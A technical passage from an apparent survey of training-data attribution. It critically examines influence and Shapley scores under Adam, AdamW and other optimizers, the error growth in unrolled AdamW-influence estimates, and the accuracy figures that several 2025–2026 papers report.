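The bound in the first column grows exponentially in $\sqrt T$, while the bound in the second doesn't depend on $T$. The difference comes from the sum of the learning rates, which never exceeds $2C$ in the second column, so the parameters can't move further than $2CG$ in total, however long training lasts. If curvature is bounded by a fixed $\Lambda$ instead of decaying, the same argument gives the same bound with $e^{2C\Lambda}$ in place of $e^{C\Lambda}$.

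A decaying learning rate isn't enough by itself. A schedule of $C/\sqrt t$, without the extra division by $\sqrt T$, sums to about $2C\sqrt T$, which brings the exponential back. Wang and colleagues defend their schedule as a common choice, but their language-model runs use warmup to a fixed peak rate followed by cosine decay. Under that schedule, the sum of the learning rates grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run, so the theorem no longer applies.

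The exponential bound is of little practical use either. If the product in the exponent is $\sqrt T$, the exponential factor is about 22,000 after 100 steps and has 44 digits after 10,000. For strongly convex losses, Hara and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks as training continues, but it is always larger than the largest possible true gap, so an estimate of zero for every sample would also satisfy it. None of these results can replace a comparison with retraining.

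### Three phases of influence in a language model

Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to study how a sample's influence depends on when it appears in training. They trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each batch, they averaged the samples' influence scores for the final model's loss on held-out text and divided the average by the learning rate at that step.

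Batches seen during a brief period at the start of training, while the loss was falling quickly, had a very high influence on the final model. Influence was low for batches seen in the rest of the early and middle part of training, then rose gradually for later batches.

The paper attributes the late rise to the number of updates still to come, since a batch's influence fades less when fewer steps follow it. The high start occurs because early gradients are much larger than those that follow, so the first batches make big changes that later training only partly reverses. Scores computed for intermediate checkpoints fit this account. The first batches lost much of their influence as training went on, but remained above later ones because they had started so high. Batches from the low stretch faded until they fell below the batches that came after them.

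The same fading appeared for a single text when the researchers trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikipedia articles. They used a copy of a training passage about a military video game as the validation example. After the first epoch, a passage about the history of war ranked as more influential for this copy than the original passage did. After the second and third epochs, the original ranked first.

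The height of the first phase is less certain than its existence. The learning rate starts near zero and takes 2,000 steps to peak, so dividing by it greatly inflates the scores of the earliest batches relative to their actual effect. It also raises the scores at the end, when the rate is low again. The phases therefore describe influence per unit of learning rate, not how much each part of training contributed.

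The formula also assumes plain SGD, but the run used AdamW with gradient clipping. Large early gradients produce large updates under SGD, whereas AdamW rescales them, so the paper's explanation for why influence starts high doesn't carry over directly. Deng and colleagues have since derived a version for AdamW, which would be a better test. Choosing data carefully only in the early and late periods worked almost as well as doing so throughout, which gives the phases some independent support.

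An individual sample's influence can change less smoothly than these averages. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predict that one sample's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next, and confirm this in a toy model. Averages over whole batches would hide many such changes, because increases for some samples cancel decreases for others.

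## Scoring a sample under one Adam step

The scores so far assume that a sample moves the parameters directly against its own gradient. This assumption fails under Adam, even within a single step, because the optimizer rescales each parameter's gradient and adds momentum from earlier batches. Wang, Mittal and colleagues say their fast method for computing In-Run Data Shapley doesn't extend directly to Adam, so they use the SGD score as a proxy. Three other methods include Adam's update in the score, but they differ in what they hold fixed.

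### What changes when Adam takes the step

Substituting Adam's update into the first-order expansion gives

$$L_V(\theta_t)-L_V(\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top}\,\frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}}+\epsilon}.$$

The denominator acts as each parameter's scale, because it is roughly the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients.

Suppose the validation gradient is $(1,1)$ and the two parameters have scales of 1 and 0.01. One sample has gradient $(0.5,0)$ and another has $(0,0.02)$. Their dot products with the validation gradient are 0.5 and 0.02, so under SGD the first sample helps 25 times as much as the second. Adam divides each gradient entry by its parameter's scale, which gives $(0.5,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The second sample now helps four times as much as the first, because its gradient is twice the usual size for its parameter and the first sample's is half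 the usual size.

Adam also uses momentum. With the default $\beta_1=0.9$, the current batch supplies only about 10% of the weight in $\hat m_{t+1}$ once the early bias correction has faded. The rest comes from earlier batches, so most of a step's loss change may depend little on the samples in its batch.

Adam's update isn't a sum of per-sample parts, because the denominator includes the batch's own squared gradient. At the first step, for example, every parameter moves by the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose a batch of two samples has gradients 5 and −1 for some parameter. The average is 2, so the parameter moves down by $\eta$. Without the second sample, the average is 2.5 (still dividing by two), and the parameter still moves down by $\eta$. Without the first, the average is −0.5, and the parameter moves up by $\eta$ instead.

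The effect on the denominator soon becomes much smaller. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the current squared gradient has 100% of the weight in $\hat v$ at the first step, about 10% at the tenth and 1% at the hundredth, and its weight settles at 0.1%. Treating the scales as fixed is therefore reasonable for most parameters after the early steps.

Using the scale from before the step works badly for parameters whose gradients are usually zero, such as those that represent a rare word. Suppose such a parameter receives a gradient once every 1,000 steps, always of the same size. Each new gradient multiplies $\hat v$ by about 2.7, so the score overstates the movement by about 65%. These are also the parameters where dividing by a small scale raises a sample's score the most.

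### LESS: the sample as the whole batch

Xia and colleagues calculate the step that Adam would take if the sample were the entire batch. In the notation used here, the update direction is

$$\Gamma(z;\theta_t)=\frac{\hat m(z)}{\sqrt{\hat v(z)}+\epsilon},$$

$$\hat m(z)=\frac{\beta_1m_t+(1-\beta_1)\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}},\qquad \hat v(z)=\frac{\beta_2v_t+(1-\beta_2)\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)^2}{1-\beta_2^{\,t+1}}.$$

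The averages $m_t$ and $v_t$ come from the warm-up run. The score then adds up cosine similarities over the checkpoints saved after each epoch, weighted by the epoch's average learning rate:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_{\mathrm{Adam}}(z)=\sum_i\bar\eta_i\cos\big(\nabla L_V(\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z;\theta_i)\big).$$

Adam rescales only the training gradient. The validation gradient stays unchanged because it multiplies the update directly in the first-order expansion.

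The paper's formula puts $\epsilon$ inside the square root. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, this would keep every scale at or above $10^{-4}$, whereas Adam's own lower limit is $10^{-8}$. Parameters with very small gradients would therefore lose much of the boost that Adam gives them.

Treating the sample as the whole batch adds the same momentum term to every sample's update direction. In the example, suppose $m_t$ is $(0,0.005)$ late in training. After rescaling, this term adds $0.9\times0.005/0.01=0.45$ to the second entry of each direction. The two samples' directions become about $(0.05,0.45)$ and $(0,0.65)$. Their dot products with the validation gradient are 0.50 and 0.65, so the second sample still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin. A harmful sample with gradient $(-1,0)$ would score $-0.1+0.45=0.35$ and look helpful.

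Adding a constant to every dot product doesn't change their ranking, but LESS ranks samples by cosine, and momentum from earlier batches can change that ranking. Without momentum, both samples have a cosine of 0.71. With it, the cosines are 0.78 and 0.71, so the first sample ranks higher. If the momentum were $(0.5,0)$ instead, the cosines would be 0.71 and 0.93, and the second sample would rank higher.

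Xia and colleagues argue that a larger batch would give the same ranking because all samples share the factor $1/b$. They derive this for SGD and say that an analogous formula follows for Adam. That is true for dot products if the scales are fixed, but not for the cosine score they use, because a larger batch shrinks the sample's gradient relative to the momentum and so changes the cosine.

The sample's gradient also affects its own scale more than a batch average would. The warm-up used batches of 128, so if gradients are mostly noise, a single sample's squared gradient is about 128 times as large as the batch average's. At the default $\beta_2$, including the sample's squared gradient in $\hat v$ raises the scale by about 50% after the first warm-up epoch (roughly 105 steps) and about 17% after the fourth. LESS therefore damps a sample's unusually large gradient entries more than the sample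 would have caused as one of 128 in a batch.

When Xia and colleagues used the scores to select data, the Adam version averaged 50.5 on the benchmarks, compared with 49.7 for plain gradients, so the correction helped only modestly.

### OptiSelect: frozen scales and no momentum

Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, score candidate texts during pretraining. At each step they draw twice as many texts as they need, score them all and train on about the better half. Anything that is the same for every candidate is useless for this choice, so they drop the momentum and the shrinkage that AdamW applies to the parameters. They also freeze the scales, which leaves

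$$\eta_t\,\nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top}\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

This score is four times as large for the second sample as for the first. With the scales fixed, it is linear in the sample's gradient, so a batch's total is exactly the sum of its members' scores.

A single Adam step applies only about a tenth of the sample's gradient, but Fan and colleagues set this coefficient to one. This choice can be defended because momentum applies the other nine-tenths over later steps. If the scales and the validation gradient barely change over the next few dozen steps, the score approximates the sample's total direct effect, including the part that arrives later.

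The full selection rule also subtracts a penalty for resembling texts already chosen for the batch. Writing $u_z$ for the rescaled gradient of $z$, the penalty is

$$\eta_t^2\,u_z^{\top}\sum_{z'\in S}u_{z'},$$

where $S$ is the set chosen so far. An exact second-order expansion would have the Hessian of the validation loss between the two factors, and Fan and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. That makes the strength of the penalty somewhat arbitrary. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies both the true curvature and the main score, but leaves this penalty unchanged. Setting the coefficient to one instead of a tenth also makes the penalty ten times stronger relative to the main score.

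### Adam-aware In-Run Data Shapley: a linearized denominator

Ding and colleagues extend the one-step Shapley value to Adam. In their main theorem as printed, each sample's value is the validation gradient times the whole Adam update. This product doesn't depend on the individual sample, so every sample in the batch would receive the same value. The derivation in the appendix shows how the value depends on the individual sample.

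The derivation first splits the numerator into $a\,m_t+c\,g_z$, where $g_z$ is the sample's gradient and

$$a=\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}},\qquad c=\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}}.$$

It then fixes the scale from before the step, $A=\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon$, and treats the sample's squared gradient as a small addition to $\hat v_t$ with weight $k=(1-\beta_2)/(1-\beta_2^{\,t+1})$. A first-order expansion of the denominator gives

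$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}}+\epsilon}\approx\frac1A-\frac{k\,g_z^2}{2A^3}.$$

Multiplying this by the numerator produces four terms. Ding and colleagues keep the one without $g_z$ and the one linear in $g_z$, and discard the two that contain its square or cube. With the sign converted so that positive means helpful, the score is

$$\phi_z\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top}\frac{a\,m_t}{A}+\eta_t\,\nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top}\frac{c\,g_z}{A}.$$

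The correction to the denominator contains $g_z^2$, so it appears only in the discarded terms. Linearizing the denominator therefore amounts to holding it fixed. Apart from the momentum term and the constant $c$, the result is OptiSelect's main score. This score is fast to compute because it is linear in $g_z$.

Keeping the correction might not improve the score. The rare-word parameter above actually moves about 61% as far as the frozen scale predicts, while the linearized denominator predicts 14%. For an even larger gradient, the linearized denominator would become negative and reverse the direction of the step.

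The printed formula implies that each sample receives the whole momentum term, which is wrong for a Shapley value under either definition of the empty subset. If Adam would still apply its momentum when no sample contributed a gradient, the term is part of every subset's payoff. Adding a sample doesn't change it, so no sample should receive any of it. If the empty subset instead means no step at all, the samples should share the term equally. Under the printed formula, the scores for a batch of 16 would together count the momentum term 16 times.

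The extra term doesn't affect comparisons between samples in the same batch, but it can distort their total scores over a run. A sample that appears when momentum points in a helpful direction gets credit for the effect of earlier batches. Removing the term fixes this.

The table shows the two samples' scores under each of the three methods, with momentum $(0,0.005)$ as before. The scores leave out the learning rate and OptiSelect's redundancy penalty.

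| | LESS | OptiSelect | Adam-aware In-Run Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier momentum | Part of every sample's direction | Dropped | Same term in every score |
| Scale | Updated with the sample's gradient | Frozen | Frozen after discarding higher terms |
| Weight on the sample's gradient | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Comparison with validation gradient | Cosine | Dot product | Dot product |
| Score for gradient (0.5, 0) | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
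| Score for gradient (0, 0.02) | 0.71 | 2 | 0.65 |

### What the reported correlations compare

Ding and colleagues report several correlations as evidence that SGD scores fail under Adam. They answer different questions.

| Comparison | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Retraining-based Shapley values under SGD and under Adam | 0.06 |
| Scores from separate SGD and Adam training runs | 0.11 |
| SGD score and true one-step changes under Adam | 0.84 |
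| Adam-aware score and true one-step changes under Adam | 0.999 |
| Fast Adam-aware score and its exact version | 0.98 |
| Fast Adam-aware score and its exact version, first ten steps | 0.75 |

The researchers got the 0.06 correlation by estimating Shapley values once with each optimizer, retraining on many subsets of the data. A low correlation would be expected if data value depends on the optimizer, but noise could also produce it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues warn that retraining-based values can vary considerably between runs of the same algorithm. Separating the two explanations would require the correlation between repeated estimates under a single optimizer. If that were also close to zero, the low correlation between optimizers would be very weak evidence that data value depends on the optimizer.

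The figure of 0.11 has a similar problem. The paper's abstract presents it as the correlation between SGD scores and true contributions under Adam, but according to the experiment's description, the comparison is between scores from independent SGD and Adam runs. These runs follow different paths through parameter space, so their scores would differ even if each formula were perfect for its own optimizer.

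Only the correlations of 0.84 and 0.999 are directly comparable, because both scores predict the loss change from an actual Adam step at the same parameters. The SGD score is clearly worse, though still useful at 0.84. The introduction gives 0.74 for the SGD proxy without explaining the difference. Across learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$, the Adam-aware correlation stayed above 0.96, while the SGD score's was lower and less stable.

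Momentum may account for some of this gap. The momentum term varies from step to step and is included in both the true changes and the Adam-aware score, but not in the SGD score. If the test pools samples from several steps, the Adam-aware score would look better partly because it predicts differences between steps, which are irrelevant to ranking samples within a batch. Subtracting each step's average before calculating the correlation would remove this advantage.

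The 0.999 correlation with the true changes is for the exact Adam-aware calculation, not the fast version with frozen scales. The fast version has a correlation of 0.98 with the exact one. If both figures came from the same samples, the fast score's correlation with the true changes would have to be at least 0.97. Over the first ten steps, when the current gradient makes up a large share of $\hat v$, the agreement between the fast and exact versions fell to 0.75 for 50 randomly chosen samples.

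Ding and colleagues justify the approximation by tracking $\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$, whose median settles at around 0.01. But that ratio is small whenever gradients from different steps cancel, even if each one is large, so a small ratio doesn't show that a single sample's squared gradient is negligible. A better justification is that new squared gradients have little weight in $\hat v$, though this applies only after the early steps.

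### Scoring rules for Sophia, Lion and Muon

Fan and colleagues apply the same frozen-state approach to other optimizers. They score a sample by multiplying the direction in the third column by the validation gradient. $g$ is the sample's gradient, $m$ is the momentum and $h$ is an estimate of curvature. For Muon, $G$ and $M$ are the gradient and momentum of a weight matrix.

| Optimizer | What the optimizer does | Direction used for scoring |
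|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Divides momentum by the root of the running squared gradient | $g/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$ |
| Sophia | Divides momentum by estimated curvature, then limits each entry to between −1 and 1 | $g/\max(\gamma h,\epsilon)$ |
| Lion | Takes the sign of a mixture of momentum and the new gradient | $\mathrm{sign}(m)\,g$ |
| Muon | Replaces the momentum matrix with one that stretches all directions equally | $G\,(M^{\top}M+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}$ |

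Sophia estimates curvature from squared gradients, using labels sampled from the model's own predictions. Its divisor is therefore on the scale of a squared gradient, whereas Adam divides by the square root of $\hat v$. If Sophia's divisor were proportional to $\hat v$ in the running example, dividing by it would favor the second sample by 400 to 1. Sophia clips each entry of its update, which would prevent such an extreme step, but the scoring rule omits the clipping.

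Lion's exact update hides most differences between samples because it keeps only the sign of a weighted sum, 0.9 times the momentum plus 0.1 times the new gradient. If a parameter's momentum is 0.1, samples with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 produce sums of 0.14 and 0.04. Both are positive, so the samples get the same score even though they push in opposite directions. Only a gradient below −0.9 would make the sum negative.

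Fan and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose that, after applying the mixing weights, momentum is at least $\kappa$ times a sample gradient's typical size in every parameter that affects the score. For normally distributed gradients with independent entries, the variance of the exact Lion score is then at most

$$8e^{-\kappa^2/2}\,\eta_t^2\,\|\nabla L_V(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

At $\kappa=4$, this is 0.3% of the largest variance that random signs could produce. However, by the paper's approximation for steady training, $\kappa=4$ requires the noise in single-sample gradients to be at most 1.25 times their mean, and the noise is usually far larger.

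The experiments use $\mathrm{sign}(m)\,g$ instead of Lion's exact update, so the bound doesn't apply to them. Under the paper's assumptions, this substitute has the same variance as the SGD score. It also reverses the sample's gradient wherever momentum is negative, which is a more basic fault. Suppose the momentum, the sample gradient and the validation gradient are all −1 for some parameter. A step on the sample would lower the validation loss, but its score under the substitute is −1. With momentum negative in about half of the parameters, many helpful contributions would be scored as harmful, and many harmful ones as helpful. Selection with this rule barely changed the results of Lion-trained models, and the reversed signs are at least as plausible a cause as the loss of spread.

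Muon acts on whole weight matrices. If the momentum matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, Muon replaces both entries with 1. Adding a sample's diagonal gradient with entries 0.5 and −0.3 changes the momentum entries to 2.5 and 0.7, but Muon again replaces both with 1, so the sample has no effect on the step. Only changes that rotate the matrix's directions alter the update. For a square matrix, slightly more than half of all possible small changes, counted by dimension, have no first-order effect on the update.

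Two samples that differ only in such changes have the same first-order score under the exact update. Small singular values in the momentum matrix magnify the remaining differences, so these don't always shrink. Fan and colleagues give an example in which Muon's scores spread out more than SGD's. The scoring rule in their experiments again departs from the exact update. It turns the gradient above into diagonal entries of 0.25 and −0.3, so it distinguishes samples that Muon would treat alike.

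### Why Adam's scaling worked for Muon-trained models

Fan and colleagues also trained models with one optimizer while scoring the data by another's rule. AdamW's scaling selected the most useful data for models trained with AdamW. It was also clearly the best for models trained with D-Muon, a Muon variant that uses AdamW for some parameters. For those models, even plain gradients did better than Muon's rule. Each result comes from a single run.

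Fan and colleagues' explanation is that selection needs scores that differ between candidates. If scores are normally distributed and the method keeps the top half, the chosen samples score on average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. To first order, the extra fall in validation loss is therefore 0.80 times the standard deviation of the scores. They confirm the 0.80 in training runs, but they calculate it from the scores themselves, and normally distributed random numbers would give the same value. The result therefore shows that the scores are roughly normal, but not that the loss fell by the predicted amount.

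They also prove that AdamW's scores have at least about as much variance as SGD's, provided that a weighted average of $\hat v$ is at most 1. This condition depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 multiplies $\hat v$ by a million and divides AdamW's variance, relative to SGD's, by a million, but Adam's steps and the order of the samples under both scores would barely change. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that AdamW scores samples better.

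The Muon rule may have done worse than AdamW's scaling because it was an approximation of Muon. The researchers refreshed it only every ten steps and left out the parameters that D-Muon trains with AdamW. An exact Muon score might have done better, but it might also have done worse, because it measures a sample's effect on the current step alone. A gradient that has no effect on that step stays in the momentum and can alter later steps once the matrix's directions have changed.

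## Following a sample through later AdamW steps, and how the errors grow

The one-step Adam scores describe only the update that used the sample. The sample's gradient also stays in both running averages and alters later updates, and the changed parameters produce different gradients at every later step. AdamW-influence, which Deng and colleagues introduced in May 2026, follows these effects to the end of training. Like SGD-influence, it estimates trajectory-specific leave-one-out, but it unrolls AdamW, the optimizer used in training.

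AdamW is Adam with separate weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\left(\lambda\,\theta_t+\frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}}+\epsilon}\right).$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Because the decay isn't part of the gradient, Adam doesn't rescale it.

Weight decay has little direct effect on attribution. At the step that used the sample, the runs with and without the sample start from the same parameters, so decay shrinks both by the same amount. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) shows that decay therefore can't change how candidate samples rank at a single step. At later steps, decay multiplies the gap between the two runs by $1-\eta_t\lambda$. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and $\lambda=0.01$, this shrinks the gap by one millionth of its size per step.

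### Removing the sample from the gradient

Under SGD, skipping a sample shifts the next parameters by a known amount and changes nothing else. Under AdamW, skipping a sample changes the batch gradient, which changes both running averages as well as the parameters. Shifting only the parameters would leave the averages as if the sample were still in the batch.

Deng and colleagues therefore make the change in the gradient. Let $q=\frac1b\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)$ be the sample's share of the batch gradient at step $s$, and replace $g_s$ by

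$$g_s(\alpha)=g_s-\alpha q.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the actual run, and $\alpha=1$ gives the run without the sample. The method estimates the change from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$ using the run's derivative with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha=0$.

Let $\delta m$, $\delta v$ and $\delta\theta$ be the estimated gaps between the alternative run and the actual one. Just after step $s$, with all operations applied to each parameter separately, they are

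$$\delta m_{s+1}=-(1-\beta_1)\,q,$$

$$\delta v_{s+1}=-2(1-\beta_2)\,g_s\,q,$$

$$\delta\theta_{s+1}=-\eta_s\left(\frac{D_s\,\delta m_{s+1}}{1-\beta_1^{\,s+1}}-\frac{S_s\,\delta v_{s+1}}{1-\beta_2^{\,s+1}}\right).$$

The factors $D_s$ and $S_s$ measure how strongly Adam's step responds to each average:

$$D_s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1}}+\epsilon},\qquad S_s=\frac{\hat m_{s+1}}{2\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1}}\,\big(\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1}}+\epsilon\big)^2}.$$

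The two terms have opposite signs because a larger second moment makes the step shorter. The paper's algorithm is the version to implement, because the printed formula for the first parameter gap leaves out the factors $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$. At Adam's default settings, this makes the formula's first term ten times too large and its second a thousand times too large.

The second-moment gap is already an approximation, because differentiation drops the $q^2$ from the true change in the squared gradient, $(g_s-q)^2-g_s^2=-2g_sq+q^2$. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) derives the same joint equations for a change to a whole batch's gradient and identifies this dropped term as a separate source of error. If single-sample gradients are mostly noise, the dropped term is typically about $1/(2\sqrt b)$ the size of the remaining term,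 or 6% for a batch of 64 and 18% for a batch of 8.

### Carrying three gaps to the end of training

Both runs use the same later batches, so their gradients now differ only because their parameters do. To first order, the difference is $H_t\,\delta\theta_t$. Each later step first updates the gaps in the two averages and then uses them to update the parameter gap:

$$\delta m_{t+1}=\beta_1\,\delta m_t+(1-\beta_1)\,H_t\,\delta\theta_t,$$

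$$\delta v_{t+1}=\beta_2\,\delta v_t+2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,(H_t\,\delta\theta_t),$$

$$\delta\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\delta\theta_t-\eta_t\left(\frac{D_t\,\delta m_{t+1}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}}-\frac{S_t\,\delta v_{t+1}}{1-\beta_2^{\,t+1}}\right).$$

The sample's score is $\nabla L_V(\theta_T)^{\top}\delta\theta_T$. The validation loss depends only on the parameters, so any difference left in AdamW's moving averages at the end doesn't affect the score.

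The Hessian appears only in the product $H_t\,\delta\theta_t$. A Hessian-vector product would compute this exactly, but Deng and colleagues approximate it with the same gradient outer products as Wang and colleagues. The method is therefore Hessian-free in the same sense as data value embeddings, and it has the same curvature errors for samples that the model fits very well or very badly.

Following every sample forward separately would take far too long, so the algorithm works backwards, as it does for data value embeddings. The matrix $W_t$ maps gaps in the parameters and the two averages before step $t$ to the gap in the final parameters. The algorithm starts from $W_T=[\,I\;\,0\;\,0\,]$, because only the parameter gap matters at the end of training. Each backward step then computes $W_t=W_{t+1}A_t$, where the matrix $A_t$ combines the three updates above. Multiplying $W_{s+1}$ by a sample's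 three initial gaps gives its final parameter gap.

### How the second moment can undo a sample's effect

Suppose a parameter has zero curvature and receives a batch gradient of 1 at every step, late enough in training that $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are both 1. At one step, a sample supplies 0.1 of that gradient. Without the sample, the parameter falls behind the actual run by about $0.01\eta$ at that step, because a new gradient gets 10% of the weight in the momentum. After ten steps the lag is about $0.064\eta$.

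Removing the sample also makes the second moment slightly smaller, so each later step is slightly longer and the parameter starts to catch up. The lag peaks at about $0.095\eta$ after 45 steps, falls to $0.037\eta$ after 1,000 and eventually disappears. A score with frozen scales would omit this recovery and give a lasting effect of $0.1\eta$.

The recovery is much weaker when gradients keep changing sign, because $\hat m$ is then small compared with $\sqrt{\hat v}$, and $S$ is small too. But Liu and Li did find delays in artificial problems with quadratic losses. When they disturbed the parameters, the first moment and the second moment separately, the effects on the loss peaked about 6, 16 and 26 steps later, respectively.

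They also tested two small image classifiers, ranking changes to a batch's gradient by their largest effect on the loss over 12 steps. Predictions that followed both moments had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.76 with the true effects. The measured effect after one step had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.57, so even a perfect one-step score can miss much of the effect over the next few steps.

### Three sources of error

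Deng and colleagues divide the difference between a score and trajectory-specific leave-one-out into three parts:

- **Configuration error** comes from a formula that doesn't match the actual training procedure. Replaying the training log supplies the right batches and learning rates, but using an SGD formula for an AdamW run requires a new derivation.
- **Algorithm error** comes from approximations that make the calculation feasible, mainly treating the run as linear in $\alpha$.
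- **System error** comes from rounding and from GPU calculations that vary slightly between identical runs. It also affects the retraining that provides the true values.

The paper measures these parts of the error for a small network trained on MNIST. With the optimizer corrected, nearly all the remaining error came from the estimated parameter gap. System error added little, as did treating the validation loss as linear across that gap. The paper attributes the error in the gap to the first-order expansion, but the measurement also includes any error from replacing the Hessian with outer products.

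The optimizer mismatch accounted for a larger share of SGD-influence's error at lower learning rates and later in training. But correcting it gave the smallest relative improvement in this network's rankings at the lower rates, probably because the SGD formula omits the division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, which can make its scores far too small but leave them in roughly the right order.

### Accuracy by model and learning rate

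The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each method's scores and the true trajectory-specific effects. All models used AdamW. The MNIST correlations are for 200 randomly chosen training samples, and the language-model correlations are for 50.

| Training run | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
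| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
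| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence does better in every row, but the size of the improvement is a poor guide to whether the scores are usable. For the convolutional network at $10^{-3}$, the correlation rises by 500% but is still only 0.090. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 53% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-2 at $10^{-4}$, the correlation rises by only 97%, but the share of correctly ordered pairs rises from about 63% to 77%.

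The nearly useless result came from an ordinary learning rate, the one Kingma and Ba suggest for Adam, and only 78 updates. At $10^{-2}$, both MNIST networks scored below 0.05. The best score was 0.948, for the fully connected network at $10^{-6}$, a rate so low that the parameters barely move in 78 updates.

The learning rate in the Llama runs also never reached the values shown in the table. It was set to rise for the first 100 updates, but the runs had only 64 (512 examples in batches of 8). In a data-selection experiment with the same model, Deng and colleagues used a rate of $4\times10^{-5}$, nearly seven times the highest rate at which they had checked the scores.

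A reverse test confirms that matching the optimizer helps. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with SGD at $10^{-3}$, SGD-influence had a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence had 0.047.

### Why errors grow with the learning rate and remaining steps

At each later step, the method ignores terms of order $\eta_t\|\delta\theta_t\|^2$. The gap $\delta\theta_t$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so over the same number of steps, doubling the rate makes these errors about four times as large relative to the gap. Liu and Li prove that the total error is the sum of the approximation errors from each step, carried forward by the same matrices that carry the gap, so if later training magnifies a sample's effect, it also magnifies the earlier errors.

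Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 runs show how the two factors combine. The table gives AdamW-influence's correlation with the true effects.

| Training data | Updates | Rate $10^{-4}$ | Rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 blocks of 128 tokens | 48 | 0.734 | 0.825 | 0.842 |
| 512 blocks of 256 tokens | 48 | 0.672 | 0.787 | 0.810 |
| 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens | 96 | 0.327 | 0.471 | 0.785 |

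Doubling the number of blocks, and so the number of updates, roughly halves the correlation at the highest rate but hardly changes it at the lowest.

The error also depends on the type of network. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. In Liu and Li's tests with a smooth network, halving the change to the gradient cut the error to about a quarter, however many steps followed. With a ReLU network, this held only at first. After 12 steps, halving the change cut the error only to a little under half, so the estimate was hardly more accurate relative to the size of the change. This happened because more units had by then switched on or off in one run but not in the other.

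More accurate derivatives don't solve the problem for long runs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the exact first-order effect by differentiating through the whole training run, without replacing the Hessian with an approximation. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to language models learning arithmetic. In an 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as the calculation moved backwards. Growth at that rate multiplies the derivative by about 1.5 over 100 steps, but by more than $10^{50}$ over the full run of 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. No real change to the parameters could be that large, so the linear approximation would hold only for vanishingly small changes to the data.

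Lee and colleagues tested the scores by removing random sets of training blocks and retraining. They then calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and observed changes in loss. Limiting the derivative's size stopped the overflow, but the LDS for the full run was only 0.22 and 0.17 with two random seeds, neither clearly better than chance. They then scored shorter stretches of training, using batches of 256 blocks. The LDS was 0.57–0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Elsewhere in the study, batch size changed along with the number of steps, so they don't name either as the main cause of poor scores.

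Influence estimates can stay accurate over 100 steps. In a language model with 152 million parameters, the median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 for four 100-step stretches. AdamW-influence did far worse on the MNIST convolutional network at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, even though that run was shorter. The language-model test used a learning rate one-fifth as high, much larger batches, a partly trained starting point and exact derivatives. It also removed many blocks at once, whereas trajectory-specific leave-one-out removes one sample.

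Parameters that have received almost no gradient can make the derivatives fail even over short stretches of training. The factor $S$ divides by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ with no $\epsilon$ added, so it can become very large when $\hat v$ is close to zero. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that short-run scores weren't finite until they added a damping constant of $10^{-6}$ to the optimizer. The constant also changes training, and at $10^{-4}$ or above the 86-million-parameter model learned no arithmetic.

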